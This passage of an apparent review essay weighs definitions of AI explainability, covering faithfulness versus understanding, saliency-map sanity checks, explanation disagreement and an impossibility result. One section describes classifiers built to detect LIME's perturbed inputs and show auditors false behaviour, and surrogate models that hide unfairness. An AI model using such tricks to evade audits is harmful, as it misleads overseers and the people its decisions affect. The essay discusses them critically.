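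They also surveyed 43 people who had used explainability methods or interpretable models, and analysed the answers of the 34 who had used post-hoc methods, 24 of whom worked in academia. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, used by 24, but respondents named 16 different techniques. Eighteen had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only 10 because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

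Even so, 15 of the 34 said the methods had helped significantly, and 11 said moderately. This could mean explanations are useful without a definition, but people who had found them useful may have been more likely to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

They do not ask for a pause in developing methods. They want authors to say precisely what a method explains and to whom, in words if mathematics does not suit, and to make claims that an experiment could refute. They answer three objections:

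- The field may be too immature for foundations, since many current methods are broken and not worth building on. They reply that foundations need not be theorems about today's methods, and could be goals and tests for future ones.
- Quick empirical work may help users sooner. They accept that it can, but think that clear principles will save more wasted effort in the long run.
- Agreement may emerge from trying things out, as it did in deep learning, where working systems came before theory. They reply that deep learning had measurable progress to follow, because predictions kept improving, and explainability has no comparable signal.

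The last reply is the strongest because it explains why waiting might not work, but its strength depends on the task. A team that uses explanations to find bugs can count the bugs it finds without a general definition of explainability.

### Naming the purpose instead

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. It follows that nobody can tell whether a technical property, such as having few rules or satisfying a symmetry, correctly defines interpretability, because there is no adequate account of the concept to check it against. A defender of formal definitions could reply that they are meant to replace a vague concept with an exact and useful one, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed, not to match it. But judging whether the new concept is useful requires knowing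 what it is for, which is also Krishnan's question.

She argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. If they treat interpretability as the goal, they overlook ways to achieve those ends without understanding how the system works. A bank that wants a justified belief in its network's predictions can check them against the outcomes of thousands of past loans. If it wants to avoid discrimination, it can compare refusal and default rates across groups. The same reasoning extends to control, which the bank can get by letting staff overrule the network and switch it off.

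Krishnan also doubts that a causal account of a network would provide a justification. Pedeferri's 2021 summary of *Against Interpretability* quotes her as comparing this to asking a person why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons fired. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue in *All you need is…. justification* that fairness, trustworthiness and people's ability to contest decisions depend less on seeing inside an algorithm than on understanding why its decision is correct. This changes what people need to understand, but "understanding" remains vague.

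Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, make a related complaint about people who build explanation methods. They describe a typical paper that says black boxes need explaining, presents a method with some mathematics and attractive pictures, and then shows that the method beats its rivals on a benchmark the authors invented. Such a paper never shows what anyone could do with the explanation. Freiesleben and König advise throwing away a technique if researchers cannot think of any situation in which it would help its recipients.

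They also deny that one technique could serve every purpose. Suppose a lender refuses somebody partly because of their age. A counterfactual explanation meant to help the applicant get a loan next time should leave age out, since they can't change it, but one meant to help them contest the decision should include it, since it may be evidence of discrimination. Once researchers choose a purpose, they know what to test, such as whether developers find more bugs or applicants find a workable way to get approved.

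Freiesleben and König also want researchers to state what they are explaining, in particular whether it is the model's prediction or the real-world outcome. This distinction resolves most of the puzzle in the salary example. Transfers help explain the model's prediction, because the model subtracts them, but not anyone's actual salary.

The best argument for keeping the general word is Doshi-Velez and Kim's point that people cannot always list in advance everything they want from a system, so checks on specific goals can miss something that matters. Krishnan herself, as quoted by Pedeferri, says she has not made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

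Freiesleben and König give a more practical reason for keeping some general definition. There is no limit to what somebody could offer as an explanation, so researchers need an idea of what counts as one before they can sensibly test which explanations help.

Some people are also owed the explanation itself. Even if Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK, the woman refused a phone contract, that its scores predicted defaults accurately and treated different groups equally, she still could not have found out whether it had used the wrong information about her.

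## Must an explanation be true to the model, or is understanding enough?

CK needed to know what the scoring system had done. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a clear letter about a factor the system never used, she might have understood it completely and then disputed the wrong thing. An account that satisfies its recipient but misdescribes the model hardly seems to explain the model.

Yet a perfectly faithful account, such as a printout of a network's every parameter, can be useless. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate that a small model with seven billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, contains 56 billion bits, and that a person reading day and night takes in about 4 billion bits a year. Reading the whole printout would take 14 years, and the reader probably still couldn't say why the model gave a particular answer.

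People who define explainability by understanding can reply that they never meant to allow false accounts. In the strict sense of the word, an applicant who wrongly believes that her postcode caused a refusal does not understand the refusal, even if she feels that she does. Leue and colleagues included correctness in their definition, but most definitions based on understanding leave it unstated. Because the feeling of understanding is the same whether the account is true or false, a lender that asks applicants whether a letter made sense will learn whether it was plausible, but not whether it was faithful to the model.

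### Four principles, two of which can conflict

NIST asks for both. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out what the agency expects of systems that are meant to be explainable:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
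- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions its designers built it for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The postcode letter satisfies the first two principles, which is why Phillips and colleagues added the third. They distinguish an explanation's accuracy from the decision's accuracy, since a system can make a bad decision and describe its reasons correctly. The fourth principle concerns cases like a bird classifier that receives a photograph of an apple and should decline to name a species.

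Phillips and colleagues, like Gilpin and colleagues, accept that meaning and accuracy are in tension. A neuroscientist might describe a new finding to a colleague in full technical detail, but give her parents a few plain sentences that omit most of it. The US weather service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" gives no reason for the warning, but people understand it at once. Phillips and colleagues call the relative importance of the two principles a "key disagreement" in the literature and say the right balance depends on the context, the users and the task.

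Their examples suggest a better answer than the one they give, which sounds evasive. In each, the speaker gains clarity by leaving something out, without saying anything false. "Your debt was too high for your income" omits the weights and the years in the job, but it is still true. The falsehood in the postcode letter makes it no shorter or clearer. A sensible rule would let explainers leave out detail but require whatever they keep to be true. Omissions can still mislead, as when a lender mentions debt and leaves out age, so the rule also has to cover what the recipient will naturally infer.

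People may not meet this standard either. Phillips and colleagues review the evidence and conclude that people's explanations of their own judgments are largely unreliable. But a bank can check an explanation of its network's decision by rerunning the network on a thousand altered applications, which it can't do with a loan officer.

### Pictures that fit a model that knows nothing

The rule is hard to apply because people are poor at spotting a false explanation by looking at it. The classic evidence concerns heatmaps of images, also known as saliency maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying the learning should change the map. They did this in two ways:

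- They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and separately one layer at a time.
- They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images, this network did no better than guessing.

They tried both tests on several networks, including a large classifier of photographs and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Maps based on the plain gradient, and on a method called GradCAM, changed a good deal. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative signals when passing them back through the network, showed no change however many layers the researchers randomised. An edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produced strikingly similar pictures. A map that outlines a bird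 looks like good evidence for the answer "bird", but the outline is in the photograph regardless of what the network has learned.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, gave mixed results. The bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, but the signs were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for the answer might now count against it. A viewer would have missed this change, but a rank correlation that took account of signs dropped to zero almost immediately.

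Later work qualified the findings about particular methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested without modified gradients was sensitive to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the data. It used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and passed the check.

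The checks can also only rule a method out. A method that turned the weights into random noise would pass both, because its output would change whenever the weights did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the weight test on its own new classifier and takes the large change in the maps to suggest that they show what the model sees, which is more than the test can establish.

### Six methods, one prediction

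An analyst who cannot judge an explanation by looking at it might try several methods and see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always did this, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

The interviewees cared whether methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. They didn't mind if the numbers differed, since they considered numbers from different methods incomparable. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Four take the *k* most important features in each of two explanations and calculate the share that appear in both, the share that also have the same rank, the share that also have the same sign, and the share that match on both rank and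 sign. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other pair by pair.

The refused loan shows that such a score can reveal a difference between two explanations without showing that either is wrong. Compared with the average applicant, income, debt and years in the job contributed −1.0, −1.5 and −1.0. Compared with an applicant who has nothing, they contributed 3.0, −3.0 and 0.5. Only debt keeps its sign, so the sign agreement is 1/3, although both lists describe the formula correctly.

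Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to models trained on criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, two methods usually put less than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP, which scored large patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

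They then showed about 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction by the criminal-records network. In 68% of the answers, participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which they would rely on, they chose the SHAP explanation in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

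As the loan example shows, this disagreement does not prove that any of the methods was unfaithful. Krishna and colleagues suspect that complex models lead methods to produce "differently false explanations", but some of the disagreement may come from methods answering different questions. The study does show that practitioners had no good way to tell these two causes apart.

One interviewee's remark is more worrying than the percentages. After seeing two explanations of the same prediction, this person said the prediction could be trusted when bankruptcy was given as a reason to refuse a loan, but not when it was given as a reason against refusing. The interviewee was judging the model by whether its explanation matched common sense. If the model really had treated bankruptcy as a point in the applicant's favour, the less faithful explanation would have earned the interviewee's trust.

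*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. This would reduce some confusion for practitioners, but agreement is not evidence of faithfulness. For example, guided backpropagation produces results similar to those of an edge detector, which does not use the model at all.

### Explanations that hide what a model does

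Explanations can also be made to mislead deliberately, and Phillips and colleagues describe several ways of doing this. Slack and colleagues wrapped a classifier in extra code that left its decisions on real cases unchanged but switched to different behaviour on the slightly altered cases that LIME uses to build its explanations. Someone checking the classifier with LIME would have received an explanation of that different behaviour, not of the real decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues built readable models that approximated an unfair one but looked much fairer than it was.

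Lakkaraju and Bastani studied whether misleading explanations could fool domain experts into deploying racially biased models. Phillips and colleagues cite them for the observation that an explanation may mimic a model's predictions and still mislead users. Rudin found the same weakness in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, but someone could also exploit it deliberately. For example, a bank whose neural network penalised certain neighbourhoods could blame short job histories instead, if the two were correlated. A rule that required only plausible explanations would reward the bank for doing so.

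### What faithfulness leaves undone

Researchers who concentrate on faithfulness rarely test whether their explanations help anybody. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The team read those, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their explanations on people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

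The true share is probably a good deal higher, since the count missed any user study reported in a paper without one of the chosen phrases in its title or abstract. Moshkovitz and colleagues' figure for leading conferences was 11%, and Suh and colleagues themselves cite a survey of 300 conference papers in which one in five used real users. Even so, most papers had no such test by any of these counts. Among the 237 papers whose abstracts suggested human involvement, 109 had not evaluated their explanations with people.

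Studies with people can also test the wrong thing. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 papers asked participants something like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", or compared the new method with an obviously worse explanation. Those questions measure plausibility. Thirteen of the papers didn't report how many people took part.

The count shows a lack of evidence, not that faithful explanations fail. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues come closer to showing that they fail. People who saw the model's real weights were worse at correcting its most obvious mistake.

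More than one explanation may also be faithful to the same model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical tasks so that they could list every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, learned to output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs was on. A program could do this by checking that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or by checking whether only the first is on and then whether only the second is.

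The researchers searched for explanations in the two usual ways. Starting from the network, they found many sub-networks that alone reproduced its answers perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of the neurons in each. Starting from an algorithm, they looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and comparing the results. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in several places in the network.

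These explanations conflict because they give different accounts of how the same network reaches the same answers, yet they all meet the usual strict standards for a mechanistic explanation. Méloux and colleagues still see two options for researchers, who could adopt even stricter criteria or accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network. Choosing the second would again mean judging explanations by their usefulness, this time to engineers.

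Yavuz looked for something similar in three small but real language models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026). Each question took two steps. For example, a model answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar" after working out that the main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step alone. The models then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, but never when the 12 neurons were chosen at random.

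Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preferred answer. This evidence is weaker than that from the tiny networks, because the two subsets might be interchangeable parts of one mechanism, and Yavuz identified them from the models' scores without checking the text the models would write. But it means that "these 12 neurons produce the answer" can be true and still overstate how much those particular neurons matter.

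A second experiment, on questions about capital cities, gives another reason for caution. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. Rather than holding information about the particular city, the neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model depended on for all the questions.

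### Why a short account of a capable model may have to be incomplete

If neither standard is enough alone, the obvious demand is for explanations that fully meet both. Suzuki and Wang proved in May 2026 that this is sometimes impossible. Four conditions cannot all hold at once:

- The AI works in a complex environment, where no short program gives the right outputs.
- It performs well.
- People can interpret its explanation.
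- The explanation is completely faithful, which means that a fixed procedure could use it to calculate the probability of every output as precisely as anyone likes.

Interpretability is hard to define mathematically, so Suzuki and Wang replace it with shortness. A short explanation may still be baffling, but nobody can take in one that is billions of characters long, so ruling out short explanations rules out interpretable ones too. Their inequality, with lengths in bits, is

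−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the right output, and Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI gives to that output, so the first term is small when the AI performs well. The explanation *e* has |e| characters of at most L bits each. C(y | x), the Kolmogorov complexity of *y* given *x*, is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. The constant *c* doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output.

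The main step of the proof is to turn the explanation into a program. A completely faithful explanation contains everything needed to calculate the AI's probabilities. With those probabilities, a standard coding method can give each possible output its own code, with shorter codes for likelier outputs. The code for *y* takes about −log Q(y | x) bits. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces *y* from *x*, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

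Suppose the shortest program for a good answer is 10,000 bits long, and the AI gives that answer a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation needs almost 7,000 bits, or about 1,000 characters at seven bits each.

A thousand characters is not much to read, which shows a limit of the result. A program can always print the answer, so C(y | x) is never much greater than the answer's length. For a loan decision, which is one bit, the inequality requires almost nothing. It becomes strict for very large outputs, such as images, or for an explanation of the whole model. If we treat a million questions as one input and their answers as one output, a faithful explanation has to contain whatever the model has learned that lets it answer them, and that can be enormous.

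The theorem also does not apply to simple environments. If Rudin is right that three rules predict reoffending as well as any other method, those rules can be short, accurate and completely faithful. Another option is to replace the original model with a simpler one and accept worse performance. Where neither option works, Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. They also want AI governance to assume that explanations are always incomplete.

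An explanation can be incomplete without being false. The proof covers only complete faithfulness, and Suzuki and Wang leave measuring partial faithfulness to later work.

A partial explanation can be true and still give its recipient almost no information. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) starts with all the models a person thinks possible and keeps those that match the prediction the person has seen. An explanation is *informative* if it narrows down what the remaining models could predict for other cases. The paper proves that gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. The same explanations become informative under a suitable limit on how complex the model can be.

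In the loan example, suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that she would have scored 2.0 if she had owed $10,000. If a change in debt could change the score by any amount, she can't infer anything about owing $12,000. If the lender also guarantees that the score never changes by more than 1.5 points for each $10,000 of debt, she can work out that any debt between $10,000 and about $16,700 would leave her with at least the 1.0 she needs. The lender's first statement is true in both cases, but it is useful to her only with the guarantee. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest giving people information about a model's stability along with the explanation.

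### Decisions that would tell the two apart

Researchers could settle the disagreement for particular uses by testing explanations on cases where faithful and merely plausible ones differ. In ordinary cases, both tend to lead to the same decision. If a lender refuses a heavily indebted applicant because of debt, someone who had never seen the formula would probably blame debt too. The explanations differ when a model does something people don't expect, so a useful experiment needs a model with an unusual behavior that the researchers know about and the participants don't.

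Researchers could write a loan-scoring formula that secretly deducts two points for certain postcodes, and invent applicants whom it refuses only because of that deduction. Some participants would get a letter that mentions the postcode, some a well-written letter that gives debt as the reason, and some a refusal with no reasons. Each participant would then decide whether to contest the refusal as discriminatory, and predict what would happen if the applicant moved house or paid off $5,000 of debt. The researchers would know the right answers because they wrote the formula.

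Parts of this design already exist. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses two-object images in which the reason for every label is known. Phillips and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with or without explanations from a machine. They also describe other experiments in which people predicted how a model would respond to a changed input.

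If the letter about debt led to decisions as good as the true letter did, the case for requiring faithfulness would be weaker, at least for applicants. If the true letter did no better than a bare refusal, faithfulness would not be enough, and the lender would need a better way to tell people the truth. Auditors might find the same letter much more useful than applicants do, so the researchers should test both groups.

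## Methods for finding what the definitions have in common

An experiment can show which refusal letters help applicants or auditors, but its designers first have to decide what counts as an explanation. They could do this by looking for what existing definitions have in common. Researchers have used several methods to find this, and their results depend on which definitions they collected, which words they treated as synonyms and how they interpreted unclear cases.

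### Counting words

The simplest method is to count the words in the definitions. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles about systems such as search engines and recommendation services, all of which reported studies with real users. They extracted the definitions of "explanation", "explainability" and "XAI" and counted the words with a Python program. They then sorted the frequent words under five questions: where people need an explanation, why they need it, who it is for, what it contains and how it works.

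| Word | In definitions of "XAI" | In definitions of "explanation" | In definitions of "explainability" |
|---|---|---|---|
| system | 21 | 4 | 9 |
| model | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| decision | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| understand | 15 | 7 | 9 |
| user | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| human | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| recommendation | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| AI | 45 | none | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues also drew a diagram of three overlapping circles, one for each term. "System", "model", "decision", "understand" and "user" fall where all three overlap. They conclude that "explainability" bridges the other two terms, because it shares words about content with "explanation" and words such as "AI" and "interpretable" with "XAI". The evidence for this is thin, because "feature", one of the shared content words, occurs only twice in the definitions of explainability, and "interpretable" only three times. One more article could change the result.

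Running the same program on the same definitions gives the same word counts, but those counts depend on the researchers' earlier choices. "Recommendation" is one of the two most common words in definitions of "explanation", and Zhang and colleagues also used it as a search term to find articles. It would probably not rank near the top in a survey of medical imaging. The researchers also counted "user" and "human" separately. Together, the two words occur 17 times in the definitions of explainability, almost twice as often as any other word in the list, whereas separately they look no more important than "model".

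Counting words also ignores how they fit together. "The system helps the user understand the decision" and "the user helps the system understand the decision" would give the same counts.

### Lining definitions up by component

Leue and colleagues compared definitions of an explanation one variable at a time, which kept the structure of the definitions. They chose four that already used variables, from Köhl and colleagues, Bersani and colleagues, Chazette's doctoral thesis, and Schwammberger and colleagues.

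| Component | Köhl | Bersani | Chazette | Schwammberger | Leue and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Separate aspect of the target | Yes | No | No | No | Dropped |
| Recipient | Any representative of a group | A group | An addressee | A group | A representative of a group |
| Context | Yes | No | Yes | No | Kept |
| Goal | No | No | No | Yes | Kept |
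| Effect | Makes the recipient understand | Makes the target interpretable | Contributes to understanding | Makes the target understandable | Contributes to understanding |

They dropped the separate aspect because the other authors used "aspect" and "explanandum" interchangeably. The explanandum can be a whole scoring system or a single refusal, so a second variable adds little. They kept the goal, although they thought it might belong to the context. Only one definition included it, so a majority vote would have removed it. The method therefore shows each decision but doesn't provide a rule for making it.

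When Leue and colleagues moved from defining explanations to defining explainable systems, they separated the system that explains from the system it explains and gave each its own context, which none of the earlier definitions had done. In their example, Bob tries several times to order coffee from a smart machine and gives up. Later, an app on his phone tells him that the machine was being cleaned. The app is the explaining system, the coffee machine is the explained system, and the explanation arrives at a different time and place from the failure. If a single system fills both roles, they call it *self-explainable*. The distinction also applies to the bank, where a consultant's software could explain a refusal that the bank's neural network had produced a month earlier.

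Leue and colleagues then drew up requirements for explainable systems and checked them against two imagined traffic scenarios. In one, an ambulance driver asks a traffic management system how to get through a junction quickly and safely. Because he needs a correct answer, they revised their definition to require that an explanation consist of "provably correct" information that "measurably contributes" to understanding.

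None of the four definitions includes either condition, so neither came from the comparison. Leue and colleagues concede that something can be an explanation without meeting these conditions, and say they added them because explanations based on false information are undesirable. The conditions are therefore recommendations about what explanations should be like.

The sample is also less varied than it looks. Leue and colleagues limited it to definitions in formal terms to avoid a detailed analysis of meaning. By their own account, Chazette's work builds on that of Köhl and colleagues, and the work of Schwammberger and colleagues builds on that of Bersani and colleagues. Schwammberger also co-wrote the comparison. Agreement among these four is therefore closer to agreement between two families of definitions. The result also depends on which definition one takes from each source. Only two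 of the four mention context when they define an explanation, but all four do when they define an explainable system.

### Splitting definitions into units of meaning

Most published definitions have no variables to compare, so Pieri, Baryannis and Papadakis, in *Formalising Explainability and Interpretability* (2026), reviewed published definitions of both terms and broke each into *semantic units*, or small pieces of meaning. They grouped the recurring units under four headings. The first is the AI system, including its data, training and inner workings. The second is the human user, including the person's mental model, objectives and background knowledge. The third is the interaction, including the message and its medium, and the fourth is the context, including conditions such as time pressure and what is at stake.

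Miller defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". In Pieri and colleagues' categories, "observer" belongs with the human user and "decision" with the AI system. "Understand" is harder to place because they list mental models under the human user but cognitive actions under the interaction, and understanding could be either. They also list types of users under the context, so a researcher counting the definitions that mention a recipient would have to look in at least two places.

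*Formalising Explainability and Interpretability* concludes that the two terms cannot be cleanly separated in the literature and are better seen as overlapping parts of one larger space. It also lists ways definitions differ, such as how formal or measurable they are and how much they depend on the user. This method, which splits each definition into units, can handle differently worded definitions that a word count would miss, but the resulting list doesn't show which units were essential and which were asides.

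Another review shows how much this work can depend on who does it. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, started with 507 search results, mainly from engineering and computer science, and kept 105. Only 56 of these defined explainability, even implicitly. From the pieces they extracted, they concluded that an explanation of behaviour consists of the important features, at least one reason, and the steps that shaped the behaviour. They defined self-explainability as a system's ability to produce such explanations while it is running.

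These formal definitions don't include a recipient, but elsewhere in the same review Beyer and colleagues write that an explanation conveys information to a specific recipient, and that the target group is the decisive benchmark for whether it is comprehensible. A coder (someone who sorts passages into categories) would therefore record a recipient only after reading the text around the definitions. Under their definition, Beyer and colleagues counted only 24 of the reviewed papers as work on self-explainability, and excluded every method based on LIME or SHAP because they don't consider a ranking of features an explanation.

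### Asking experts as well as reading papers

In *Explainable software systems*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022) describe how they arrived at their definition of an explainable system, which has variables for the system, aspect, addressee and context. They searched 18 journals, conferences and workshop series by hand and selected 104 papers, then added 125 more by following citations to and from those papers, a technique called snowballing. All three chose papers independently and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.81 for the search and 0.87 for the snowballing. If chance alone would have produced agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.81 would mean they agreed about 90% of the time.

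Those figures show only that the authors agreed on which papers to include, not that they agreed on what the definitions in them meant. To settle the meanings, each author labelled the relevant passages separately. The three then grouped similar labels and discussed them until they agreed.

They took the results to a four-hour online workshop with six philosophers and psychologists. Each participant had written a definition beforehand, so that neither the literature nor the discussion would influence it. The group compared these definitions with the ones from the papers and worked towards a consensus. The variables in the resulting definition reflect differences in the literature, where authors wanted explanations of nine aspects of a system, including its inner logic, its intentions and its knowledge about the user.

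Making understanding central to the definition was more a matter of judgement. The supplementary material to *Explainable software systems* lists 71 of the 229 papers, a little under a third, as highlighting its importance. This doesn't mean that the other two thirds disagreed, since not all of them offered a rival definition. Chazette and colleagues also say that understanding is practical to rely on because questionnaires and usability tests can measure it.

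The choice of sources may also have helped. About a third of the 104 papers came from one series of workshops on explainable AI, and 27 came from three philosophy journals. The hand search did not cover NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the machine learning conferences where Moshkovitz and colleagues found so few user studies, although snowballing could have brought in papers from them. The review also stopped in March 2020, before chatbots based on large language models came into wide use.

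In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) covered more disciplines, eight in all, including law, sociology, labour rights and healthcare. They tabulated definitions from 16 papers and invited 18 experts to an online round table in April 2021. They also traced the origins of the main words. "Interpret" comes from a Latin verb that could mean "explain" or "translate", and in mathematical logic, to interpret one theory in another is to translate it in a way that keeps its theorems valid. They therefore call an AI system interpretable if people can "translate its working principles and outcomes in human-understandable language" without affecting the system's validity.

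Word origins are weak evidence for what a word should mean now. Graziani and colleagues mention that "clue" once meant a ball of thread, but people no longer use it that way. The paper also gives separate definitions for some fields alongside the global one, so the experts didn't settle on a single meaning for every field. The definition for sociology requires a relationship of trust between human and machine.

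Two groups of researchers combined reading with expert discussion and reached different definitions. Suppose a loan officer can make each refusal clear to the applicant, but nobody can put the scoring system's general working principles into words. The system is explainable with respect to its refusals under Chazette and colleagues' definition, but it is not interpretable under Graziani and colleagues' definition, which requires translating the working principles as well as the outcomes.

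### Where the results agree

Despite these differences, Zhang, Leue, Pieri, Chazette and Graziani and their colleagues all found the same three elements: an AI system or some part of it, a person, and an attempt to make the system or part understandable to that person. This agreement is better evidence of common usage than any one study, because the material ranged from user studies to legal and sociological discussion. The five results are not all independent, since Leue and colleagues used Chazette's work as a source. Beyer and colleagues' formal definitions are an exception, but the text around them refers to a recipient and to understanding.

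Definitions that mention context agree less than they seem to. For Chazette and colleagues, a context is a situation made up of a person, a system, a task and an environment. Zhang and colleagues describe their "where" category as the context in which people need an explanation, but the words they put in it include "AI", "system", "model" and "decision", which describe what the explanation is about. Merging the two categories because both groups use the word "context" would create a shared element that isn't in the definitions.

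The studies' findings on whether explainability and interpretability differ are more compatible than they first seem. Graziani and colleagues name eight works that clearly distinguish the terms and six that equate them, and infer that distinguishing them is more popular. But they count Lipton among the eight after citing him, a few paragraphs earlier, as an author who uses the words interchangeably. Moving him to the other group would make the count seven each. Pieri and colleagues' finding of overlap would be compatible with either count, because authors who each distinguish the terms, such as NIST and Krajna and colleagues, can still produce an overlap by drawing the line in different places.

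These methods don't show which definition anyone should adopt. Even if every published definition left out correctness, that would not mean that a letter that names the wrong factor explains a refusal.

### Replacing the concept

Rudolf Carnap's method of *explication*, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact and useful one, offers a way to make such a choice. His example was the everyday concept of a fish, which once covered whales because they live in water. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales. People had not been misusing the word, but the new concept was more useful because zoologists could state many more general truths about the animals it covered.

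An explication begins by clarifying the old concept informally, with examples of what it should and should not cover. Someone then proposes an exact replacement and judges it by four criteria:

- *Similarity*: it covers most of the cases that the old concept covered.
- *Exactness*: clear rules settle when it applies.
- *Fruitfulness*: it helps people to state general truths or, more loosely, to do useful work.
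- *Simplicity*: it is as simple as the other criteria allow. Carnap considered this the least important.

The informal step matters because "explanation" may stand for several concepts. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) lists five modern philosophical theories of explanation, each with a different definition. Four of them treat explaining as pragmatic, which roughly means that it depends on the people involved and their purposes. The survey defines explainability as "the potential of information to be used for explaining". On that definition, the loan formula is explainable information even if nobody reads it. Testing whether applicants understand their letters requires a different concept.

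Palacio and colleagues came close to testing a definition for fruitfulness. They defined explanation and interpretation, then used the definitions to compare LIME, SHAP and MDNet and identify each method's strengths and weaknesses. Helping with such a comparison is some evidence that a definition is useful. A stricter test would use several rival definitions for the same task and see which helped most.

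If the purpose is to help refused applicants contest mistakes, the criteria might settle the choice between Leue and colleagues' original definition and their revision. The original requires information that contributes to understanding. The revision also requires that the information be provably correct and its contribution measurable.

The second version is more exact and clearly rules out the letter that cites a postcode the formula never used. But it loses similarity, because it also rules out a loan officer's true and helpful account if nobody has proved it correct. Its fruitfulness depends on the model. A lender could derive a letter directly from the three-term formula, and a regulator could check the derivation. For the bank's neural network, hardly any letters might qualify, so the definition couldn't help the bank tell a good letter from a bad one.

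For this purpose, it seems better to require the information to be correct without requiring a proof. That would exclude the postcode letter and keep the loan officer's account, but the requirement would be less exact because people would sometimes disagree about whether an account was correct. An engineer designing the ambulance driver's system might reasonably require a proof, since the driver could be hurt if the answer is wrong.

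Explication therefore goes beyond the other methods but also depends on them. Judging similarity requires knowing how people already use the word, which counting, comparing and coding can show. Researchers who set out to describe usage also sometimes make choices of Carnap's kind without saying so. For example, Chazette and colleagues' point that understanding is measurable is an argument about fruitfulness, and so is Leue and colleagues' appeal to the ambulance driver.

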